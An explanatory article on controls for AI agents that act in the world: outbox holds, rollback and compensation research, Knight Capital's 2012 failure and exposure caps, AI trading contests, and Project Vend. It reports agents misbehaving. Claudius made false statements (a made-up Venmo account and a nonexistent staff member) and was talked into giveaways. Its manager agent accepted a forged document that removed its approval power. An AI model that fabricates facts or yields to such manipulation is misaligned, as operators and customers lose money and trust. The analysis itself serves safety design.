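With approvals granted, tasks took 23% longer than without protection. Comparing the two sets of figures gives an approval wait of roughly 12 seconds per task. A person busy with something else could easily take an hour to respond, and then the time Cordon saves elsewhere would hardly matter.

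Chen and colleagues attribute the savings in time and tokens mainly to Cordon cutting off long unsafe runs. Harmless tasks have no such runs. Cordon's own work took up 22–23% of the running time, again excluding waits. If it took up the same share of a harmless task and saved nothing, it would lengthen the task by about 30%.

In 15 trials based on five scripted failures, Cordon's rollback undid local changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, left none behind and let the task resume every time. Two common ways of restoring files with Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences and never let the task resume. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 of the 15 trials. The whole sequence of failed step, rollback and resumption took 179 milliseconds with Cordon and 100–111 with Git, a difference nobody would notice. These results don't apply to messages that have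 already been sent.

Much of Cordon's protection still depends on the person answering its approval requests. In the approve runs, Cordon made an average of one request per workflow, and the policy was to say yes. Cordon had found the danger, but a yes would presumably have let the dangerous action through. If the people answering were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, they would refuse about 6 of 45. They might do better with Cordon because it can show them where a message came from, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

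The paper gives no false block rate. It does report success rates on harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks. On one, the agent with Cordon completed 90% of tasks, against 87.5% for the unprotected agent, and on the other both completed 100%. These rates are reassuring, but they would be the same if the agent had finished tasks after several needless approvals or by working around wrongful blocks. For an operator who has to staff the approval queue, the most important missing figure is probably the number of approval requests per harmless task.

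### From sagas to agent transactions

Cordon uses an idea from databases called a transaction, which is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. That is hard to guarantee when a task runs for hours or involves several companies' computers. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a task into smaller transactions, each with a compensating action. If a travel agency books a flight and a hotel but then can't get a car, the compensating actions cancel the hotel and then the flight. Each step in a saga takes effect immediately, so any harm is repaired afterwards, whereas an outbox is meant to prevent it.

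Early work on agents also favoured repair. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge code before it runs. Its system therefore lets the agent act and lets the user undo the action afterwards. Before deleting an email, for example, it could save a copy. A sent email can't be undone, so the system instead limits the possible damage, for instance by letting the agent read mail but not send it. An outbox is less restrictive, because the agent can still write the email.

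*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an action can be undone before allowing it to run. It uses a hand-written table to work out how to reverse the action, scores the reversal from 0 to 1 by its weakest step, and refuses the action if the score is below 0.80. Kang, Cho and colleagues tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Weaker models often gained on airline tasks, but the score of the best-performing model on those tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Capable agents probably have fewer mistakes to prevent and lose more legitimate actions, though the scores don't measure prevented harm. POLAR also gives zero to any action labelled as having an external side effect, so an outreach agent could not send any messages under the tested policy.

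*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies the database guarantees more broadly. A group of steps becomes visible only after it passes validation. If it fails, the system discards the steps or compensates for them. Their agent scored 10.6% better than the best existing agents, but its work was data analysis, where a failed attempt can be thrown away.

Rollback remains rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and found 27 with any rollback mechanism, compared with 269 on retrieving stored information. The figure of 27 overstates what is available for agents that act on the outside world, because it also counts works on restoring an agent's own memory and repairing a half-finished workflow. The survey considers reversing an effect on the outside world the rarest of the three.

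### When the remedy fails

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) directly compared holding actions with compensating for them. They ran a workflow that included sending an email and made it fail in five ways, 100 times each, so that the email should never have gone out. Their system, which holds emails until the end, let none of the 500 through. A saga let 400 through because it had already sent them and no later step could recall them. In matching runs where the email should have been sent, every system delivered all 500.

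Holding works only if the system correctly identifies which actions to hold. When the researchers mislabelled the email so that the gate did not apply, 300 of the 500 were sent.

Compensation can fail even when an action has an inverse, because compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions and failure modes (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*). An agent may be allowed to charge a customer but not to issue a refund. Or it may request the refund and receive no answer, so it can't tell whether the money has moved.

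Agents handle that uncertainty badly. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on business tasks such as renewing a subscription. The agents normally completed 83.5% of tasks. When an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost, they recovered in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the effect in 53% of trials, and in all 400 trials of five workflows with no safeguard against repeats. These were ordinary actions, but a refund is the same kind of request, so an agent that retries one blindly may pay twice.

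The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every retry so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. On the three tested services that supported such keys, every agent that could do the task recovered without duplicates. The key works only if the service checks it, which the agent's operator can't control.

Agents can do better with help deciding when to check, wait or retry. When Zhu and colleagues gave two models advice from a planning program, the number of tasks confirmed as safely completed rose from 9 to 30 out of 58. But almost half the tasks still lacked that confirmation, and the planner had a complete list of the ways each service might respond, which a real operator rarely has.

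A successful compensation may itself do harm. Waghmare and Sufi found this problem in their file test and again in a database, where deleting a table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone else had added. Similarly, an email asking 40 people to ignore the attached salary list will prompt some of them to open it.

Other people may also have lost something that nobody can give back. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a booking system. When its user asked it to undo this, it could not restore the member's place. The study found no effective repair in 42 of 695 cases (about 6%). Compensation is even harder when several agents work at once, because one agent may already have acted on what another wants to undo.

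Designers disagree about whether a remedy needs separate authorisation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats permission for an action as permission to compensate for it if the original conditions no longer hold. *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorisation. Advance permission is faster, which matters when a wrong booking costs more to cancel every hour. But it is riskier when the remedy pays out money, because a fraudster could try to trigger refunds. A sensible compromise is to authorise remedies in advance up to a fixed amount and send the rest to a person for approval.

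A language model should probably not improvise the remedy. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM, a 2025 system that applies sagas to agents, for relying on model prompts that can produce false information. An agent that misread the task may misread it again while repairing the damage.

### A product that holds actions

Developers can already use a simpler version of holding. *Actions*, from the internet company Cloudflare, documents a feature that lets developers building agents on its platform mark an action, such as a refund, as "durable-pause". When the agent calls that action, the platform stores the request and ends the agent's turn without carrying it out. A person can find the request in a list of pending requests minutes or days later. If they approve it, the platform runs the action and the agent continues. If they reject it, the platform closes the request.

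This is an approval gate for single actions, without Cordon's links between actions or its checks on the whole task. If an agent proposes a refund and an email about it, the reviewer may see two separate requests. However, the reviewer can answer later, and nobody has to keep a connection open in the meantime.

The platform also keeps a ledger so that an action with a stable key does not run twice after a crash. The ledger has a gap where *UndoBench* found most of the problems. If an action times out, by default after 30 seconds, Cloudflare deletes the action's entry so that the agent can retry. But a payment company may have taken the money just before the timeout. Unless that company recognises the retry as a repeat, the customer may pay twice.

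Other products reverse changes after an agent has made them. The data security company Rubrik released a "rewind" feature in August 2025 that restores files, databases and code from snapshots. Devvret Rishi, Rubrik's general manager for AI, said in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and actions outside the customer's own systems are harder to undo.

### When the agent needs a reply

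Ten independent emails can wait in an outbox until the agent has written the last one. A reviewer can then see whether two contradict each other or one customer is about to get three. miclchen's essay *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* estimates that a person could review 20 routine actions this way in two to five minutes.

Cordon can't hold all the messages in a conversation until the task is checked. For example, an agent may have to ask a supplier which parts are in stock before it can choose what to order. If the question stays in the outbox, the supplier won't answer and the task stops. Cordon requires every external effect to be still waiting at release, but the agent can't write its second message until the supplier has answered the first, so the two can never be in the outbox together.

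The operator therefore has to divide the task into one release per message. A conversation with ten messages from the agent needs ten checks. At the third check, the reviewer sees three messages and two replies, but nothing that comes later. The outbox is then little more than an approval gate that keeps the earlier messages. Reviewing is also slower because the reviewer has to recall the conversation each time, and the other side has to wait for each check.

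How much protection is lost depends on when a mistake becomes visible. Suppose an agent looking into an anonymous complaint asks a manager who worked on a certain evening, then which of those people work in the packing room, then whether any of them has asked for a transfer. Each question is harmless alone, but together they reveal who complained. The check on the third message can still prevent the worst of the harm if it includes the first two. Cordon's links should therefore carry over from one release to the next, because if each message starts a new record, the third check covers only a question about transfers.

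Carrying the record over doesn't help when the early message is the mistake. Imagine an agent that promises a customer a replacement by Friday and asks for the delivery address. The customer replies with an address on an island where the firm does not deliver on Fridays. With both messages in view, the error is obvious, but the agent learned the address only because the promise had gone out. In general,

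share of mistakes a check can stop ≤ share already visible when the message leaves

For a batch of independent emails, that moment comes at the end of the task, when the check can use everything the agent has found, but for the first message of a conversation it comes near the beginning.

If the agent is falsely told that a held message has gone out, it may take the silence for a refusal and write to another supplier, or follow up on a message nobody has received. Mohammadi and colleagues have their system tell the agent that the message is queued. This is more honest, but the agent still can't continue without a reply.

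Cordon's tests provide little evidence about any of this. One of the harmless benchmarks, τ-bench, involves conversations with a simulated customer, so the agent's replies must have gone out one at a time. The good score there suggests that Cordon does not break a conversation, but it doesn't show whether Cordon can catch a harmful one.

Some actions that need an answer can be taken immediately and compensated for later. Atomix makes hotel and flight reservations right away, because the agent needs real confirmations, and cancels them if the trip falls through. The operator may have to pay a cancellation fee. This works for a booking with clear cancellation terms, but not for a letter, which has none. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes a lost deposit that no compensating action can return, and argues that the system should then give the user a decision about what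 to do next. It also warns that making most steps easy to undo changes how people treat the steps that aren't. Someone used to clearing an outbox in one click may check the first message of a conversation just as quickly.

An agent can limit the damage by asking for the address before it promises a date. The operator can also hold all actions that don't need a reply, such as payments and changes to customer records, in the outbox until the conversation ends. The final check then covers the most consequential steps and can take all the replies into account. But if a payment the agent has already promised is cancelled at that point, the other side may have started work because of the promise, and the operator will owe them an apology and perhaps compensation.

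## Trading: Knight Capital and limits on AI traders

An order to buy shares can rarely be held in an outbox until a task is finished, because the price may have moved by then. A person also cannot approve each order when a program sends thousands a minute. Trading firms instead use limits that a computer checks before each order is sent, and switches that stop a program altogether. These controls are older than AI agents, and one of their best-documented failures involved ordinary software. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, an American firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, sent unintended orders for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

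### How the old code came back

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, traces the failure to a program called SMARS. SMARS took in large orders and filled each by sending smaller ones to exchanges. It still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

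In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on August 1. Knight intended the code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From July 27 Knight installed the code on SMARS's eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. Installing software in stages often exposes a fault before it spreads, but it didn't expose this one, presumably because no customer's order used the flag until the programme opened.

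When the market opened, seven servers handled these orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order had been filled and kept trading. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 small customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it did not own and would have to buy later at the market price.

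Knight could have caught the fault before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them. Once trading began, staff looked for the fault while SMARS went on sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Going back to the previous version is normally a sensible first response to a bad update, but the fault was in the old code, so those servers began to run Power Peg too.

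### Limits that were not connected

Knight had several limits and monitors in place that morning:

| Limit or monitor | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Price limit of 9.5% above or below the best current price | It did not cover orders that arrived before the open, as these 212 had |
| $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained shares collected | Nothing linked it to the program that sent orders |
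| Position limits for some trading groups | They ignored orders that Knight had sent but not yet filled |
| Automatic shutdown after losses | It covered only some strategies of one trading group |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | It sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged in heavy trading |

The $2 million limit came closest to what Knight needed. Senior staff saw a large position building up in that account when the market opened, but they had to remember the limit to recognise that Knight had exceeded it. The account also held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

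Knight was already violating the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which was adopted in November 2010 and whose first requirements had applied since July 14, 2011. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met those requirements. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when another desk kept using test data after an exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that desk's system but did not review its other systems.

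Operators of posting agents put little effort into review partly because strangers bear most of the harm. Knight left its limits unconnected even though its own money was at risk. A firm that bears the loss has a reason to check, but only for failures it has thought of. The legal penalty added little to that reason. Knight paid $12 million, less than 3% of what the trades had cost, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

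### Why most of the trades stood

The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and only those at prices at least 30% away from the opening price, Daily Maverick reported. Most of Knight's trades were much closer to the market price. Exchanges had adopted fixed thresholds for cancelling trades after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The threshold was 10% for a single cheap stock, but wider when one event affected many stocks at once.

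The other party to a trade may have resold the shares or bought something else with the money. Cancelling millions of trades would have moved Knight's loss to people who had done nothing wrong. Mary Schapiro, then SEC chair, said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses", according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Fixed thresholds also let everyone else know quickly which trades would stand.

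Knight therefore had to offset the trades instead of undoing them. Popper (2012) reported that it lost $440 million when it sold the shares it had bought by accident, and put the cost at about $10 million a minute. Wagner (2012) reported a total loss of $764.3 million for the third quarter, including a $143 million charge for the harm to Knight's brand and competitive position.

### The rules for automated trading

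Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers that connect directly to an exchange, whether they trade for themselves or for customers. They must have automatic checks that stop an order before it reaches the market. One set of checks catches likely mistakes, which are orders that are unreasonably priced, too large, or part of a run that seem to duplicate each other. Another blocks any order that would push the total money at risk for a customer, or for the whole firm, past a fixed threshold. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

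The EU's rules are more detailed. Since January 2018, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send to an exchange. The message limit is much like the rate limit for email. After a program has repeated a strategy a set number of times, it must shut off until a member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds. Every firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on all exchanges.

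The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, although the SEC's rule does not mention a kill switch.

Checks on single orders would have done little to protect Knight. Its trades averaged about 100 shares (397 million shares ÷ 4 million trades), so no reasonable size limit would have stopped them. A price limit would have helped only in the stocks whose prices moved most. But a program that compared the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it would have found 212 going in and millions coming out. The harm was visible only in the total, much as the leaks in Cordon's tests were visible only across the whole task.

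### Five minutes or a fixed sum

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, if someone had used a kill switch after five minutes, the loss would have been about $51 million.

An exposure cap works from the size of the position instead of the time. Adding the shares it had bought to the shares it had sold short, Knight built up $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $148 million a minute, and it lost about 7 cents on each dollar. If the position grew evenly, different controls would have had roughly these results:

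| Control | Orders stop after | Total position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that worked | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
| Kill switch after five minutes | 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| Exposure cap of $200 million | 81 seconds | $200 million | $14 million |
| Exposure cap of $50 million | 20 seconds | $50 million | $3.5 million |
| Exposure cap of $2 million | under 1 second | $2 million | $0.14 million |

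The estimated losses under the caps are probably too high, because a firm can sell a small position without moving the price much. But Knight would have kept its losses that low only if the cap also counted orders it had sent that were not yet filled. Otherwise those orders would have kept filling after the cap blocked new ones.

The cap also has to add purchases and short sales together. Some risk measures subtract one from the other, and by that measure Knight's final position was only $350 million. If the position and losses had grown at an even pace, a $50 million cap on the net figure would have stopped the orders after more than six minutes, with a loss of about $66 million, which is worse than the five-minute kill switch.

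The main advantage of a cap is that it limits the loss however fast the program trades. If SMARS had traded ten times as fast, a person who took five minutes to act would have allowed a loss of about $500 million. The $50 million cap would have stopped the orders in two seconds instead of twenty, with the same loss. A person using a kill switch also has to notice a problem, be fairly sure of it and have the authority to act. Knight's staff noticed almost at once but kept the system connected while they looked for the cause. A kill switch is still necessary for problems the cap doesn't measure, such as a program that stays within its limit while placing orders that mislead other traders.

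A cap on the number of trades gives much weaker protection. Knight's trades added about $1,700 each to its position, so a cap of 10,000 trades would have held the position to about $17 million. The same cap would let a program that trades $1 million at a time build up a $10 billion position. It would also stop a harmless program that makes many tiny trades.

An exposure cap limits the loss only indirectly, because

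loss = size of position × share by which the price moves the wrong way

and the cap fixes only the first factor. For shares bought without borrowing, the price can't fall by more than 100%, so the loss can't exceed the cap. A short seller has no such protection. Shares in Wizzard Software, one of the stocks affected by Knight's orders, rose from $3.50 to above $14. Anyone who had sold $1,000 of them short at the lower price would have faced a loss of more than $3,000.

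A firm can instead cap the loss, for example by selling everything once it is down $10 million. That works if prices move gradually. If a $200 million position falls 10% overnight, the firm has lost $20 million before it can sell anything. Selling in a hurry then pushes the price down further, so the final loss may be larger.

### Ten thousand dollars for each model

In October 2025 the American start-up Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures for 17 days, in a contest called Alpha Arena. Each model could take positions worth up to 20 times its money, and nobody was allowed to intervene, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

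Two of the six models made money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, and $4,126 for GPT-5, which finished last. Sina gives somewhat different balances for the four losing models, but by either set of figures the six models together lost between 28% and 30%.

The leverage limit of 20 times did little to restrict losses. At that limit, $10,000 supports a $200,000 position, so a 5% move in the wrong direction wipes out the whole $10,000, and cryptocurrencies often move that far in a day. The size of the account was the control that mattered, because it capped each model's losses at an amount Nof1 had chosen in advance.

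For a second contest in late 2025, Nof1 entered eight models in four versions of the test, with $10,000 for each entry, or $320,000 in all. The models traded contracts tracking American technology shares. One version imposed strict loss limits and another allowed extra borrowing. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the entries together lost about a third of the money in two weeks and that only 6 of the 32 made a profit.

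With identical instructions, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. A cap of 500 trades would have stopped Qwen early without affecting Grok, although both had the same $10,000 at stake. Frequent trading does lose money through fees. If buying and selling again costs 1% of the account, about 70 rounds use up half of it even when prices don't move. A cap on the size of each position wouldn't prevent this, because no position is large. The operator needs a limit on the total loss since the start, which a separate account provides automatically.

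The contests are weak evidence of whether current models can trade profitably. They were short, the models saw far less research than a hedge fund has, and the models' developers have since released better ones. But models also did poorly in other contests. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 and found that the median model made money in only two. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that giving a model money and "just having it go" is "not a thing yet". The company's next contest had not started by late November 2026.

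According to Sina, Nof1 also found that small changes in the wording of the instructions had large effects on how often the models traded, in which direction and with how much money. An instruction such as "keep positions small" is therefore a poor substitute for a limit that the exchange or broker enforces.

### Brokers that let agents trade

By the summer of 2026, ordinary customers could also give agents real money to trade with. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that Public, Robinhood, Coinbase and SoFi launched products for this between the end of March and the end of June.

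Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own agents on May 27. The agent trades in a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there. The customer gets a notification for every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. Summer Yue had no such switch when her agent was deleting her email. For shopping, the agent gets its own virtual credit card with a spending limit that only the customer can change. The customer can also choose to approve each purchase.

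In September Robinhood offered ready-made agents, built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, to all its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that customers can limit how much an agent trades at a time and require it to ask before each trade. According to Finder, the ready-made agents ask for this approval by default.

Asking customers to approve orders is unlikely to protect busy accounts for long. Customers had opened over 150,000 accounts for their own agents by late September, and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform, or about 200 per account if spread evenly. If only a tenth of these were orders, each customer would have to approve about 20 a day. In Anthropic's test, people who had already answered many prompts refused far fewer dangerous commands.

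The separate account protects the customer better than the limit on each trade. A customer who deposits $1,000 can lose no more than that, as long as the agent can't borrow, sell short or take on similar obligations. The limit on each trade reduces the damage from a single large mistake, but an agent can still lose the whole $1,000 through a series of small trades.

However, the account limits only which money the agent can use. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. An agent that also reads news and social media for trading ideas is exposed to prompt injection. If it can send messages, an attacker could obtain this information without making a trade.

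Robinhood also warns that agents' strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". The company promotes agents that trade overnight while the customer is asleep, when a one-tap switch on a phone is little use. It doesn't supervise or audit the agents customers connect, and it accepts no responsibility for losses caused by the agents' decisions.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

A funded wallet can also end up holding far more than its owner intended. On February 20, 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, a cryptocurrency, and told it to turn the money into $1 million. ForkLog reports that strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. Soon afterwards, a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent the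 user its entire holding of the token, about 52.4 million units, worth roughly $250,000 at the market price.

Reports differ on the cause. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* gives Pash's explanation that the agent lost its memory in a crash and, when it restarted, mistook all the tokens in the wallet for ones it had just bought. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent a thousand times as many.

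A cap of $1,000 per transfer would have worked in either case. At the market price, 52,439 tokens were worth about $250, so the cap would have allowed the intended gift and blocked the actual one. A limit on the number of transfers would not have helped, because the agent made only one. Pash had in effect set a cap of $50,000 by putting that much in the wallet, but the strangers' gift raised the amount at risk to about six times that without any decision by him.

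If such a cap is set in dollars, the program that checks transfers needs a price for the tokens, and the price of a thinly traded token can be wrong or easy to manipulate. The recipient in this case could sell the tokens for only about $40,000, because few people wanted to buy them. A cap on the share of the wallet's tokens that may leave in a day doesn't need a price.

Anyone who takes over the agent must also not be able to change the cap. In March 2025 an intruder got into the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, and had it transfer about 55 ETH, worth around $100,000 (OECD, *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked*, 2025). An approval button on the same panel would not have helped, since the intruder could have pressed it. A limit in the wallet itself, which only a separate key could change, would have kept the loss to the amount the operator had chosen.

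### What regulators have said about agents

Under Rule 15c3-5, a broker with direct access to an exchange has to run its checks on customers' orders whether a person or an agent wrote them. These checks exist to protect the broker and the market. They give almost no protection to a customer whose agent loses a $5,000 deposit on a series of bad but ordinary trades, because those trades never come near a limit.

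The SEC has not proposed special rules for agents. FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* summarises 2026 remarks in which the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new set of rules. He accepted that AI can spread errors through the financial system unusually fast. Firms should expect the SEC to examine how they govern their models and whether they can explain them, but it will not tell them which to use.

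In June 2026, House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) wrote to the SEC to ask how it would protect investors who use trading agents and who would be accountable for the results. They requested a reply by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public response as of August 13.

FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, has been more direct. Its December 2025 report listed risks including agents that act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them. It suggested that firms restrict what agents can do and track their actions. In its next report, published a year later, FINRA asks firms to tighten their controls on AI for 2027 (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). In this guidance, FINRA tells firms to have limits but lets them choose the amounts.

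### What stopping costs

Staff may hesitate to stop a trading program because a false alarm loses business. At Knight, that lost business would have been small compared with the potential trading loss. The firm's revenue in 2011 was about $1.4 billion, or roughly $14,000 for each minute the market was open, and SMARS handled perhaps a tenth of its trading. With losses of $10 million a minute, disconnecting the whole firm would have been worthwhile even if the chance of a real fault had been one in 500. The staff did not know the loss would be that large, but they could see the position growing. If the firm had written a rule in advance, such as "disconnect first if an unexplained position passes $50 million", they would not have had to weigh these risks during the incident.

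The cost of missed trades for an AI trader depends on how good those trades would have been. In most of the contests that Flat Circle followed, the median model lost money, so stopping a typical model early would have saved money. But when an agent sells shares to pay a bill or trades to reduce a risk, a missed order leaves its owner without the cash or still exposed to the risk. Paper trading, in which the agent's orders are only simulated, can help an operator estimate how often a proposed cap would block useful trades.

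Stopping a trading program also freezes whatever it already holds. Suppose an agent buys $1 million of shares and is about to sell $1 million of index futures to offset losses if the market falls. If the kill switch stops it between the two orders and the market falls 3%, the owner loses about $30,000 that the futures would have covered. Cancelling all unexecuted orders, as the EU's kill function can, may also cancel the orders meant to sell if the price drops too far. A better switch blocks orders that would increase a position and still allows those that reduce it. This check has to run in a separate program from the one at fault, since SMARS itself could not detect that its orders had already been filled.

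Most evidence on badly timed halts comes from stocks and whole markets, where results have been mixed. Schapiro said halts in individual stocks had helped to limit the damage from Knight's orders, according to CMS's *SEC* (2012). But on August 24, 2015, US exchanges paused trading more than 1,200 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. The prices of some funds fell far below the value of the shares they held, partly because the traders who normally close such gaps could not hedge. In January 2016 China introduced a halt for its whole stock market, which stopped trading on two of its first four days. Many investors apparently hurried to sell before the next halt, and the authorities suspended the system.

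A limit on one agent is much less disruptive, because everyone else can keep trading. That may change if many customers use the same few models with similar settings. The lawmakers' letter warns that such agents could all make the same trade independently. They could also all reach their loss limits within minutes of each other and start selling, which would push prices down further and trigger other agents' limits.

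## Bargaining and selling: Project Vend and agent marketplaces

A broker's computer can check the price and quantity of a trading program's order before it reaches the market, and block it if it breaks a limit. But a bargaining agent works mostly in sentences. It quotes prices, promises delivery dates and hints at how much more it could concede, and any of these can cost its operator money before there is an order to check. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude run a small shop and haggle with its customers. In other experiments, agents have bargained with each other in simulated markets and, in one case, over people's own belongings.

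### Tungsten cubes below cost

*Project Vend* describes how an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked over Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Its email tool could not send real email, and Andon Labs' staff answered as the wholesaler without telling it, so a mistaken order could not reach an outside supplier.

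The shop's net value fell from about $1,000 to just under $800, according to Anthropic's chart. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. An employee had jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost.

Customers also talked Claudius into discount codes, into lowering prices it had already quoted, and into giving some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was a good point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. If a shop adds a markup *m* to its costs and then gives a discount *d*, it covers those costs only when

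(1 + *m*) × (1 − *d*) ≥ 1

so a 25% discount for nearly everyone requires a markup of at least a third.

Claudius made some false statements. For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up. It reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This did little harm because the customers knew they were dealing with an experiment, but members of the public might have sent their money to a stranger.

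A checkout that rejected any price below cost would have stopped the giveaways and the loss-making cube sales, however persuasive the customer was. It would also have blocked sensible below-cost sales of food about to expire, unless a person could override it. It would not have corrected the payment details, which belong in a fixed message that the agent can't edit. It also would not have made Claudius accept a good offer. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

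### Procedures and an AI manager

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added shops in New York and London. According to the December follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the phase went on. Anthropic changed many things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped, but the company considers mandatory procedures among the most effective changes. Claudius now had to research a product's cost and delivery time before quoting either. The prices and delivery times it quoted increased but were more realistic.

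Other changes took decisions away from the agent. Claudius could send a payment link and collect the money before it ordered anything. It could browse suppliers' websites but couldn't pay them, so it had to go to a person for every purchase. Anthropic doesn't report how long those checks took or how many purchases the person refused.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Meanwhile store credits doubled and refunds, which return the full price, tripled. The shop therefore lost some of the money it had saved on discounts, although some of the increase may just reflect higher sales. A single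 weekly cap on discounts, refunds and credits combined would have limited all three, even if the agents switched from one to another.

Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of its manager, Seymour. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, including an eagerness to please. An engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. Seymour called the idea "brilliant" and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures, and Seymour cancelled the plan. The contract was worth $260, which is below any spending limit a shop could reasonably work with, and requiring a signature would have helped only if the signer knew about the law.

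Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters run the shop in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. The newspaper reported that they showed the agents a forged document in which the company's board suspended Seymour's power to approve spending. Seymour eventually accepted it, and everything became free. A minimum price in the checkout software doesn't depend on what anyone tells the agents, whereas a manager that learns of its authority through messages can lose it the same way.

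### A store with a lease

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses, opening Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop with a three-year lease, in the spring of 2026. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers. Luna started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left by September, according to an SFGate article that Slashdot quotes. That is a loss of roughly $8,000 a month.

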